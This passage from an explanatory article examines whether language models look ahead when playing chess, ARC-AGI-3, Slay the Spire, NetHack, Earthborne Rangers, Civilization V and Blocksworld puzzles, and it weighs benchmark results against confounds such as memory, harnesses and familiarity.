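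Stockfish also graded individual moves. A move counted as a blunder if it lowered the model's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The non-reasoning model GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 11.2% for the reasoning model o4-mini at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. Across the same three setups, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top choice rose from 4.1% to 10.8% to 19.5%. Every graded move was legal, so reasoning improved the choice of moves as well as the handling of instructions.

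The strongest models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest setting corresponds to a rating of about 250 on chess.com, and each step up adds 125. o3 at low effort scored 71.9% against the setting rated 750 but only 3.0% against the one rated 1375. Kolasani and colleagues estimated o3's overall rating at 758, somewhat above the chess.com average of 611.

That estimate is lower than o3's results against the stronger settings suggest. By the Elo formula, a score of 71.9% against an opponent rated 750 implies a rating of about 913, and 3.0% against one rated 1375 implies about 771. The overall estimate is below both, even though it includes 35 extra Elo points because o3 always played Black. o3 must therefore have scored worse against the weakest settings than a player of its strength should. Timeouts may be part of the reason, because they counted as losses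 in this stage however weak the opponent was.

Among the models that played the engine, ratings correlated with scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming (correlation 0.69). This suggests that coding and chess may draw on some of the same abilities, but there were so few models that the correlation isn't statistically significant (p = 0.089).

The ratings are now out of date. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that by May 2026 GPT-5.5 at medium effort led the LLM CHESS leaderboard with a rating of 1532, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1511.

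### Illegal moves, misread boards and bad choices

A model can lose a chess game because it fails to follow the instructions, because it tracks the position incorrectly, or because it tracks the position correctly but picks a bad move. Only the last of these could be a failure of lookahead.

Kolasani and colleagues isolated the effect of having to request information by putting the board and the legal moves straight into the prompt, so that the model only had to pick a move. With both models at low effort, o4-mini's score against the random player rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, and Grok 3 Mini's rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. The chess was the same as before, so having to request information accounted for nearly all of the points o4-mini had been losing and about a quarter of those Grok 3 Mini had been losing.

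They also paired reasoning models that often broke the rules of the exchange, such as DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-4.1-mini, which follows instructions well but won no games against the random player. The reasoning models proposed moves and GPT-4.1-mini submitted one. Every game then finished normally, and the pairs won much more often than the reasoning models did alone. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore choose moves better than its original win rate of 23.3% suggested.

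Finding legal moves without a list is a more direct test of whether a model understands the position. The researchers removed the list of legal moves and gave the position in FEN, a line of text that records where every piece stands. Compared with games that used FEN and included the list, o4-mini fell from 95.0% to 86.7% and Grok 3 Mini from 63.3% to 36.7%. *ChessBench* (2026), a paper credited to Claude itself, reports a more extreme case in which a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. A model can choose from a list without picturing the board, so the 27% of moves that were still illegal must have another cause. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, 95% to 99% of the moves made by Opus models that reason are legal, so the set-up probably explains much of the 8% result.

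Other evidence also suggests that models can have a poor grasp of the board. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) rotated legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which changes the text but not the value of the position, and found that six models often called the rotated positions illegal.

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *CHESSQA*, tested the parts of chess knowledge one at a time, with 3,500 questions in five categories:

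- Structural questions cover the rules and the board, including what the position is after up to 15 further plies.
- Motifs are recurring patterns, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others.
- Short tactics are puzzles from Lichess whose solutions take fewer than six plies. The model has to give only the first move.
- Position judgment means choosing which of five scores is closest to an engine's evaluation.
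- Semantic questions ask which of four comments fits a move.

GPT-5 with reasoning scored highest, at 79.3% overall. It answered 97% of the structural questions correctly but only 40% of the position judgment questions, where guessing would give 20%. Short tactics were hardest for the models in general, with a mean score of 17.4%. Turning reasoning on raised scores by 14.7 points on average, and raised GPT-5's score from 44.0% to 79.3%.

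Wen and colleagues conclude from the two weak categories that models lack implicit search and long-term planning. The results only partly support this. Position judgment tests evaluation, and a strong human player can often judge a position without working out any particular line. GPT-5's low score there could mean that it searches badly or that it never learned to recognise a two-pawn advantage. The short tactics do require a sequence of moves, but the puzzles are public and millions of people practise on the same site, so a model may have seen many of them before and could be recalling the answers.

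Wen and colleagues also read GPT-5's wrong answers. Some involved pieces that weren't on the board, and others included an illegal move partway through an otherwise sensible line. In some, the analysis was sound, but GPT-5 then gave a worse move than the one it had worked out. Adding a list of the pieces to the prompt improved overall scores significantly, so misreading the board contributed to the errors, even for models that could answer direct questions about it.

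A model that nearly always plays legal moves can still lose track of the board when it looks ahead. To move legally, it needs only the current position, which the prompt usually contains. To look ahead, it must also keep track of positions it has worked out itself, such as those after a capture, a recapture and a check. It can misplace a piece in the third of these positions, choose its move because of that error, and still play a legal move. The structural questions about later positions test this skill directly, and GPT-5's 97% suggests that it could usually update a board when someone else supplied the moves. To look ahead, it would also have to decide which moves to consider while updating the board.

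### New positions and five human players

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) reduces the risk of recall by using 100 positions that appear nowhere else. A program plays the first six moves for each side at random to move the game away from known openings. Stockfish then finishes the game at a randomly chosen strength. Afterward, Stockfish at full strength searches the game for positions with a single best move that the weakened version missed. The program discards positions where the best move merely captures an undefended piece or captures a more valuable piece with a less valuable one. About five games are needed to produce one puzzle. The model receives the position in FEN and scores only if it submits the best move.

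In October 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, fixing problems that it or an outside auditor, Generality Labs, had found. Several Claude configurations had often used up their text allowance without submitting a move, so they got no credit for anything they had worked out. The new harness prompts a model to continue if its response is cut off, and to move immediately when its allowance runs out. Epoch AI describes scores on the two versions as broadly similar but not exactly comparable.

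It also gave five people 20 puzzles each to solve alone, without an engine. One player's score is out of 19 because they accidentally saw a solution.

| Player's rating | Correct | Mean time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| 2000 (online) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |

In December 2025 the best model scored less than 40%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64.0% on the first version, the highest of 55 models, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The five people tested had a somewhat harder sample of 20 puzzles, on which models score an average of 5.4 points lower than on the full set. After adjusting for this, Sol would rank behind the two best players and ahead of the other three. But someone who solves 15 of 20 puzzles could have a true success rate anywhere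 from about 53% to 89%, so five people and 20 puzzles are too few to tell whether Sol is better or worse than a strong club player.

New positions can still contain familiar tactics, and only the first move counts toward the score. Epoch AI remarks that the right move in one example is fairly straightforward, but that it is less clear why nothing else works. A model could find that move without working out why any of the others fail.

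Of the four players who reported times, the 2400 player was both the most accurate and the fastest. Either quick recognition or efficient search could explain this. The rise from under 40% to 64% shows that models got better at finding strong moves in positions they had not seen, but it does not show how they find them.

### The pace in chess and in mathematics

Google's models have the highest ratings among those that play unaided. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort was rated 2243 in mid-November 2026. That converts very roughly to 2130 on the international chess federation's scale, the level of a strong club player. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1867, both at high effort. Princeton's Queen, which has an engine network inside it, rates 2697 with that network and 514 without it, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess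 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

Carbon's rating is based on 13 games and Fable's on 11, so their order could still change. Carbon's 95% interval (2038 to 2449) overlaps with that of Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a year earlier and is rated 1963. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was rated 2178. The top rating has therefore risen little since February, although Carbon costs about $0.35 a game and Gemini 3.1 Pro about $3.95. Most of the year's progress came from other developers catching up. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was rated 1072 in December 2025, about 900 points below Astra.

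Judging by test scores, progress in mathematics was faster. Anthropic's models went from below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% with Claude Fable 5 within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. But percentages and chess ratings aren't directly comparable. A test score can rise quickly when models pass the difficulty level of most of the problems, and then it stops near 100% however much the models improve, while a rating has no such upper limit.

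The order of the models is easier to compare. All the chess ratings here are at high effort.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Chess rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | below 10% | 1010 | 657 to 1364 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |

OpenAI's three models improved in both mathematics and chess. Astra's chess rating is 409 points above Sol's, so by the Elo formula Astra should score about 91 points in a hundred games against Sol. But GPT-5.5 was far better than Opus 4.5 at mathematics and far worse at chess. GPT-5.5's chess ratings ranged from 378 to 523 across four levels of reasoning effort, with no upward trend as effort increased.

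The same GPT-5.5 led the LLM CHESS leaderboard in May, where at medium effort it was 21 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, with both at medium effort, it is 1,573 points behind. Doroshenko reports that a third ranking, the AI Chess Leaderboard, had Gemini 3.1 Pro first in its reasoning mode in April, with 1869. Different rating scales can shift all the models up or down together, but they can't turn a small lead into a deficit of that size. The harnesses also differ in several ways. LLM CHESS lets a model ask for the legal moves and hides the earlier ones, whereas the Lichess-scale leaderboard supplies the earlier moves and leaves the model to work out what is legal. It's unclear which difference matters for GPT-5.5. Until someone runs the same model under both sets of rules and changes one thing at a time, neither its 378 on the Lichess-scale leaderboard nor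 its 1532 on LLM CHESS is good evidence of whether strength in mathematics carries over to chess.

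## Results in unfamiliar games and long games

Strong play in an unfamiliar game is better evidence of lookahead than strong play in chess. Language models' training data includes so much writing about chess that they may be recalling their strong moves. In a game that few people have written about, a model has far fewer good moves to recall and has to work out more of its play from the rules.

Results in unfamiliar games and long games depend on more than lookahead. A player who isn't told the rules has to explore and then infer them. A long game also tests memory, since something learned in the first hour may matter in the third. Luck decides some of the results in games with dice or shuffled cards. Matching a human beginner may not take much lookahead, since Collins and colleagues found that people seem to search little in their first games.

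### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based video games without instructions. Its organisers announced in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that they wanted games that are easy for people and hard for AI, and they released the benchmark in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to try actions to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games with a total of 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 more for a competition.

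ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, turning observations into predictive rules, working out the goal, and planning a route to it. Only the planning is lookahead, but it depends on the other three, because a player who has inferred a wrong rule will predict the wrong consequences.

Players score more if they use fewer actions. For each level that a player completes, the score is roughly

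(h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the player's own number. In the example given in the benchmark's original paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, so the model scores 1%. A player may restart a level at any time, but the restart counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. Trial and error can therefore replace lookahead, at the price of a lower score.

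The organisers set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished, but nothing extra for using fewer actions. Pressing a key to see what happens often takes less effort than predicting the result, so the participants could probably have used fewer actions if their pay had depended on it.

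When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.37%, according to 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. Squaring makes this increase look steeper than it was. A model that completed every level would score 0.37% if it used about 16 times as many actions as the baseline, and 30.2% if it used about 1.8 times as many. Real models also lose points by failing to finish levels, so these multiples are only illustrations.

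### One model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and up to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness on the same semi-private games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to keep in its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's tools for long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and use compaction to condense the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long.

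| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model was the same in both harnesses, so the gap between their scores comes from how much of its earlier work it could keep. If Astra had been unable to plan a route to the goal, a better memory would not have brought it close to 100%. In the Standard harness, it probably spent many actions rediscovering things. This can lower a score a lot even when the model completes every level. A model that completes them all with 26% more actions than the baseline scores 63%. In the cases that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) with the Provider Adapter, which also suggests that it repeated work in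 the Standard harness.

Reasoning effort mattered much less when Astra could keep its earlier work. Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point with the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting, it presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from the record of the conversation. Either these games need only short plans, or Astra could do much of the planning without long written reasoning.

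Astra's notes in the Standard harness contained plans. One entry that ARC Prize quotes, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists three changes to the parts of a mechanism in order. Other entries record the turn number and the player's position and direction. A plan written before acting is better evidence of lookahead than a high score, although the organisers chose these examples because they stood out.

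The harness also affects comparisons with earlier models. Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the official leaderboard, which presumably used the Standard harness at the time, so Astra's 62.7% is the fairer comparison. Opus 5 also did much better in other conditions, scoring 96.2% on the public games when the developer Jeremy Berman gave it a computer, on which it wrote its own solvers.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer per level. Before the launch, the organisers expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could solve the games. They now say that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally acts about as efficiently as a person. Part of Astra's advantage may also come from memory, because it had a written record of what it had tried, while the human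 participants had no scratch pad.

The organisers call the result meaningful progress towards generalization but do not claim that Astra is AGI, which they define as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. They point out that the games are tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Deterministic rules also make lookahead easier, because each sequence of actions has only one outcome, and a player who knows the rules can work it out without allowing for chance.

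### Slay the Spire and the role of luck

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game in which chance affects almost every decision. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, an account of one trial with the game's 2026 sequel, describes how it is played. In each fight, the player draws a hand of cards and spends limited energy to play some of them. Between fights, the player picks a path on a branching map and adds cards to the deck. A player who dies has to start again. Playing one hand well requires lookahead within a turn, but a card added to the deck may matter only many fights later, and nobody can work through all the draws in between.

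A chess player assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, but a player facing a shuffled deck has to average over the possible draws. Suppose a risky play is worth +8 if the right card comes up, which happens one time in four, and −2 otherwise. Its average value is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × (−2) = +0.5, so a safe play worth +1 is better. The player who takes the risk will still come out ahead one time in four, so measuring skill at such a game takes many runs.

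Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb, released in October 2026, has models play Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. Only months before the release, the leading models could barely beat the game (Chen, 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). Within six months, the best models improved to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), where Astra wins 98%. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of runs and Astra 17%, while the other models win almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85%.

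Models have a lot of prior knowledge of the original game, which is nearly ten years old, so the researchers also tested them on the sequel. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, where top players win about 95%. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, so Astra's higher win rate there doesn't mean that it plays the sequel better. The result still suggests that prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the scores on the original, although much of what a player learns from the original is probably useful in the sequel.

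Luck can't explain why models win so rarely at the hardest setting, because human players and a program built for the game both do far better. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine that won 90 of 100 games with one of the game's characters. It learned from scratch by playing about 13.8 million games, and it examines up to 262,000 positions for each move. The engine combines a very large search with a very well-trained heuristic evaluation, so its results don't show which of the two the language models lack. It also doesn't have to navigate a screen.

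Long runs magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a run has 50 stages, each equally likely to kill the player. A player with a 96.5% chance of surviving each stage wins 0.965^50, or about 17% of runs, which is roughly Astra's win rate at the hardest setting. Winning 85% of runs takes a survival rate of about 99.7% per stage. Astra may therefore get through nearly every fight and still lose most of its runs. Its fatal mistakes could be failures to foresee consequences, but they could also be misread cards or wrong clicks.

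NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from the 1980s, is another long test. Astra won it on 21 September after 37,140 turns. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) says he believes this is the first recorded win by a language model. In January, several models had struggled at the game using a harness Kenny built by hand. Astra wrote its own harness, kept its memory in files and could consult the game's source code. It came close on its first attempt and won on its third. The model, the harness and the memory had all changed since January, so the win isn't good evidence that any one of them was responsible.

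### Practice at Earthborne Rangers

A player who remembers earlier attempts should also improve from one to the next. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Almost everything happens through cards, so poor vision shouldn't hold a model back much. The benchmark uses the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays them repeatedly, can take notes, and is told that only its last few playthroughs count. The maximum score is 21 objectives.

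Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that leading models' scores stayed roughly flat with practice in July 2026, although the models had the rulebook, a card database and up to 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored modestly better than those of a year earlier because they started higher. The models also explored little. Players build a 24-card deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, but each model used the same one of 32 broad deck types in at least half of its practice playthroughs.

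They also played poorly from round to round. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Strong players first use cards to neutralise animals and obstacles, which leaves them more rounds for objectives. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 often went straight for the objectives and lost 2.1 cards a round to fatigue, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a player who moves at random. At those rates, a day lasts about 7.7 rounds for the models, 15 for the expert and 5.3 for the random player. The models' mistakes look like short-sighted choices, though misunderstanding what the animals do might lead to the same mistakes.

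Astra's scores were much higher when it came out, partly because of one card that lets a player bypass much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that Epoch AI banned it on 22 September because the benchmark would otherwise measure whether a model can find a single trick. Several other leading models scored about the same without the card. Finding the trick may have taken lookahead, since the player has to see what the card makes possible over many rounds, but a player could also stumble on it and write it down.

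Epoch AI compared the models with people recruited from its benchmark creators' personal and professional networks. It recruited 15 people, and two dropped out. Each person could play up to ten times, and only the last two playthroughs counted. The best person achieved all 21 objectives. Since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. The comparison is inexact because the people played in July and August, before the ban, and the best of them used the card that models can no longer use. Thirteen people with varied experience of the game are also only a rough guide to what people in general can do.

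Models have since begun to improve with practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it has only two and must do well immediately. In July the difference was either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. It omits Opus 5.5, perhaps because that model's large gain came in only one setting.

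The comparison with human learning is less exact than the title of Ou's article suggests. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI subtracts their score in the first two playthroughs from their score in the last two. Participants knew that their early playthroughs wouldn't count, which could make their improvement look larger than it was. Epoch AI reviewed the records and found that participants tried in earnest from the start, so the distortion is probably small.

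### When players change their plans

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure when a player foresees trouble, which final scores in these games don't show. It uses Civilization V, a strategy game that lasts hundreds of turns. Language models chose the overall strategy, such as whether to try to win by conquest or by science, while the game's own AI handled the tactics. The researchers trained a separate program to estimate each player's chance of winning at every turn, then looked at when players switched from pursuing one kind of victory to another.

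Most language models switched strategy about two to six times a game, usually when their chances were already low. A player who looked far ahead would sometimes switch earlier, before the position got worse. Late switching only suggests limited lookahead, because a winning player has little reason to switch. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, are also old by the standards of late 2026. The best of them matched the game's built-in strategist, with ratings of about 1500, and all beat a version that chose technologies and policies at random, rated 1339.

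### Separating lookahead from memory

In 2026, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to nearly 100%, while the top chess rating for unaided play has risen little since February. A general improvement in lookahead should have helped in both. The difference fits better with improvements in skills that chess hardly requires, such as working out the rules and keeping track of discoveries over a long session. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers may also have trained their models on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, and because a percentage score can rise more quickly than a chess rating.

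Memory can explain Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, since only the harness and the effort setting changed. The improvement from Opus 5's 30.2% to Astra's 62.7% is harder to explain. Astra may have looked further ahead, inferred the rules sooner or taken better notes. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes but found Astra's unusually precise and dense, which supports the note-taking explanation but doesn't rule out the other two.

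In EBR-bench, the gain from practice must come mostly from memory, because a model can carry lessons forward only through its notes and the condensed record of its conversation. The settings for condensing the conversation can matter as much as the practice. In August, Epoch AI found that condensing it sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Each change was worth between two and three objectives, about what most leading models gained from practice in October. In July, the outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them.

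Lookahead is more likely to show in how well a model plays before it has had time to practise. Better lookahead could also explain part of the progress in Slay the Spire, where the screen shows much of what the player needs to know and a model depends less on notes. But knowing the cards better or clicking more accurately would also raise the win rate.

To reduce the role of note-taking, Epoch AI gave every model the same strategy guide in July, containing all the advice that an experienced player could think of. The models gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives and stayed well below the expert's 20, so poor notes were not their only problem. A later version of the guide, which recommended a particular deck and listed explicit steps, helped more. The steps may have helped because the models had trouble turning general advice into a sequence of moves, which is a planning problem. The recommended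 deck could also explain the improvement, since the choice of deck strongly affects the score. Testing the deck and the steps separately would help distinguish between these explanations.

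## Tests that vary how familiar or how long a problem is

Experimenters can change one thing at a time more easily in a puzzle than in a long game. They can keep the rules the same and make a problem look less familiar, or keep it familiar and make the solution longer. An unfamiliar appearance should hurt a solver that relies on recall much more than one that looks ahead.

Results for longer solutions are harder to interpret. A longer solution may involve more choices, or just more steps of a procedure that the solver already knows. Someone who adds up 500 numbers by hand will probably make a mistake, even though the task involves no planning.

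### Chess positions from common to random

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on 1,500 chess positions, 500 in each of three grades of familiarity. They couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they estimated familiarity from a database of master games:

- Common positions had appeared in at least 1,000 of those games.
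- Unusual positions came from a program that played ten random legal moves for each side. The researchers kept only positions that were missing from the database.
- Random positions came from a program that scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side across the board.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish measured how much the move lost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum. The table gives the average loss for moves written as coordinates, such as e2e4, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

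| Model | Common | Unusual | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern at its lowest reasoning setting, with illegal moves rising from 2.2% in common positions to 17.0% in unusual ones and 72.0% in random ones. The 72.0% is partly due to a length limit. The prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format, but in 200 of the 500 random positions Claude began to write out its reasoning and ran out of room. This happened in only one unusual position and in no common one. Excluding those answers, 54.3% of its moves in random positions were illegal.

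Newer models improved mainly in familiar positions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average loss fell by 73% in common positions, 42% in unusual ones and 14% in random ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it fell by 68%, 14% and 1%. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that progress slows when a model has little relevant material to draw on. That conclusion applies to models that answer almost immediately. Moving GPT-5 from minimal to moderate reasoning cut its loss in random positions by 66%, far more than the two model upgrades combined.

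Reasoning helped at every level of familiarity, but GPT-5 wrote much more when the position was unfamiliar. The figures below compare its minimal and moderate reasoning settings.

| Positions | Reduction in loss | Average reasoning tokens | Reduction per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 83% (46 centipawns) | 3,400 | 24 points (13 centipawns) |
| Unusual | 84% (371 centipawns) | 11,800 | 7 points (31 centipawns) |
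| Random | 66% (551 centipawns) | 17,000 | 4 points (33 centipawns) |

Pleiss and colleagues emphasise the relative gain per token, which falls steeply as positions become less familiar. Measured in centipawns, however, the gain per token rises, because a model that loses only 56 centipawns a move in familiar positions has little room to improve. The comparison has only two settings, so neither measure shows how much the last thousand tokens contributed. If the first few thousand tokens help most, the average gain per token will fall whenever a model reasons for longer, whether or not the position is familiar.

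The three grades differ in more than familiarity. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions but 0.4% of the common ones, and being in check makes most moves illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in about 1% of the others. Almost all of its remaining illegal moves were therefore failures to deal with a check. A move that ignores a check is illegal because the opponent could capture the king on the next ply, so these may be failures to look one ply ahead. GPT-5 may also have misread boards with pieces in unusual places.

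Random placement probably also leaves more pieces open to capture, so a careless move does more damage. Pleiss and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of familiarity, and they had no human players to compare with the models. They put more weight on illegal moves than on weak ones because the rules are the same in every position, and a person who knows them should slow down but not break them. This is a good argument about the models that answered without reasoning, which broke the rules more often in random positions even when they were not in check. It applies much less to GPT-5 with reasoning, which made no illegal moves in the unusual positions.

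### Blocksworld and its disguises

Puzzles with invented names allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change how a problem looks without changing anything else. The usual choice is Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks to reach a goal. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the puzzle's four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one on the table, stack one on another, and unstack one. The solver can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it.

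Suppose that A stands on B, B stands on C, and D stands alone. The goal is to have B on D and C on A. This is an example problem, with letters in place of numbers, from Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. The shortest plan has six steps:

1. Unstack A from B.
2. Put A on the table.
3. Unstack B from C.
4. Stack B on D.
5. Pick up C.
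6. Stack C on A.

Lookahead helps at the second step. The solver could legally put A on D instead, but B has to go on D later. A would then have to move again, and the plan would take at least eight steps.

A disguised version of a block-stacking problem replaces words such as "unstack" with unrelated words or random letters but keeps each action's conditions and effects. Classical planners, programs that search for a plan using only the formal description, do equally well on both versions. A model that relies on recalling texts about stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised one.

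Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University introduced a set of such tests in *PlanBench* (2022). In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported results on 600 problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. Among models without long reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B solved the most, 62.6%, while GPT-4o solved 35.5%. None of these models reached 5% on the disguised problems. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back.

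OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Because that disguise might have been in the training data, the researchers made a new one from random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop, from 94% to 52%, in Logistics, a set of delivery problems. Reasoning had clearly made the model less dependent on familiar words, but the model still depended on them a great deal.

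The model also did far worse on longer plans. It solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed 20 to 40 steps, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28. Random slips can't easily explain such a drop. If a typical short plan had nine steps and each step was equally reliable, a score of 97.8% on short problems would mean that about 99.75% of steps were right. At that rate, the model would still complete about 91% of 40-step plans. Each step must have become harder in the larger problems, perhaps because there were more blocks to track or more ways to go wrong. An apparent limit on how much o1-preview could reason about each problem may also have lowered its score.

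The model also often failed to recognise impossible problems. The researchers added a requirement to 100 of the small problems to make the goal unreachable. The model recognised this in 27 cases and gave a complete plan, which could not work, in 54. With so few blocks, a solver that carefully compared the alternatives, or just checked its final plan, should have noticed much more often.

### Models that match classical planners

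The results from 2025 and 2026 are much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes for each problem on a single processor core.

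| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

When random strings replaced the ordinary names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. If Gemini mainly relied on familiar words, its score should have fallen much more. It may have recognised some problems by their structure, since in its reasoning it often identified the disguised Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. It consistently identified four of the eight domains this way and never identified the other four. With the names disguised, the number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. Recognising the domain therefore doesn't seem to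 explain why its score fell so little.

Small Blocksworld problems have become easy for the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench datasets, including disguised Blocksworld, without planning tools. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and its scores varied widely between datasets. The more powerful GPT-5.4 still did much better with planning tools than without, so strong results from one developer's models don't necessarily extend to another's.

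### Long procedures and the Tower of Hanoi

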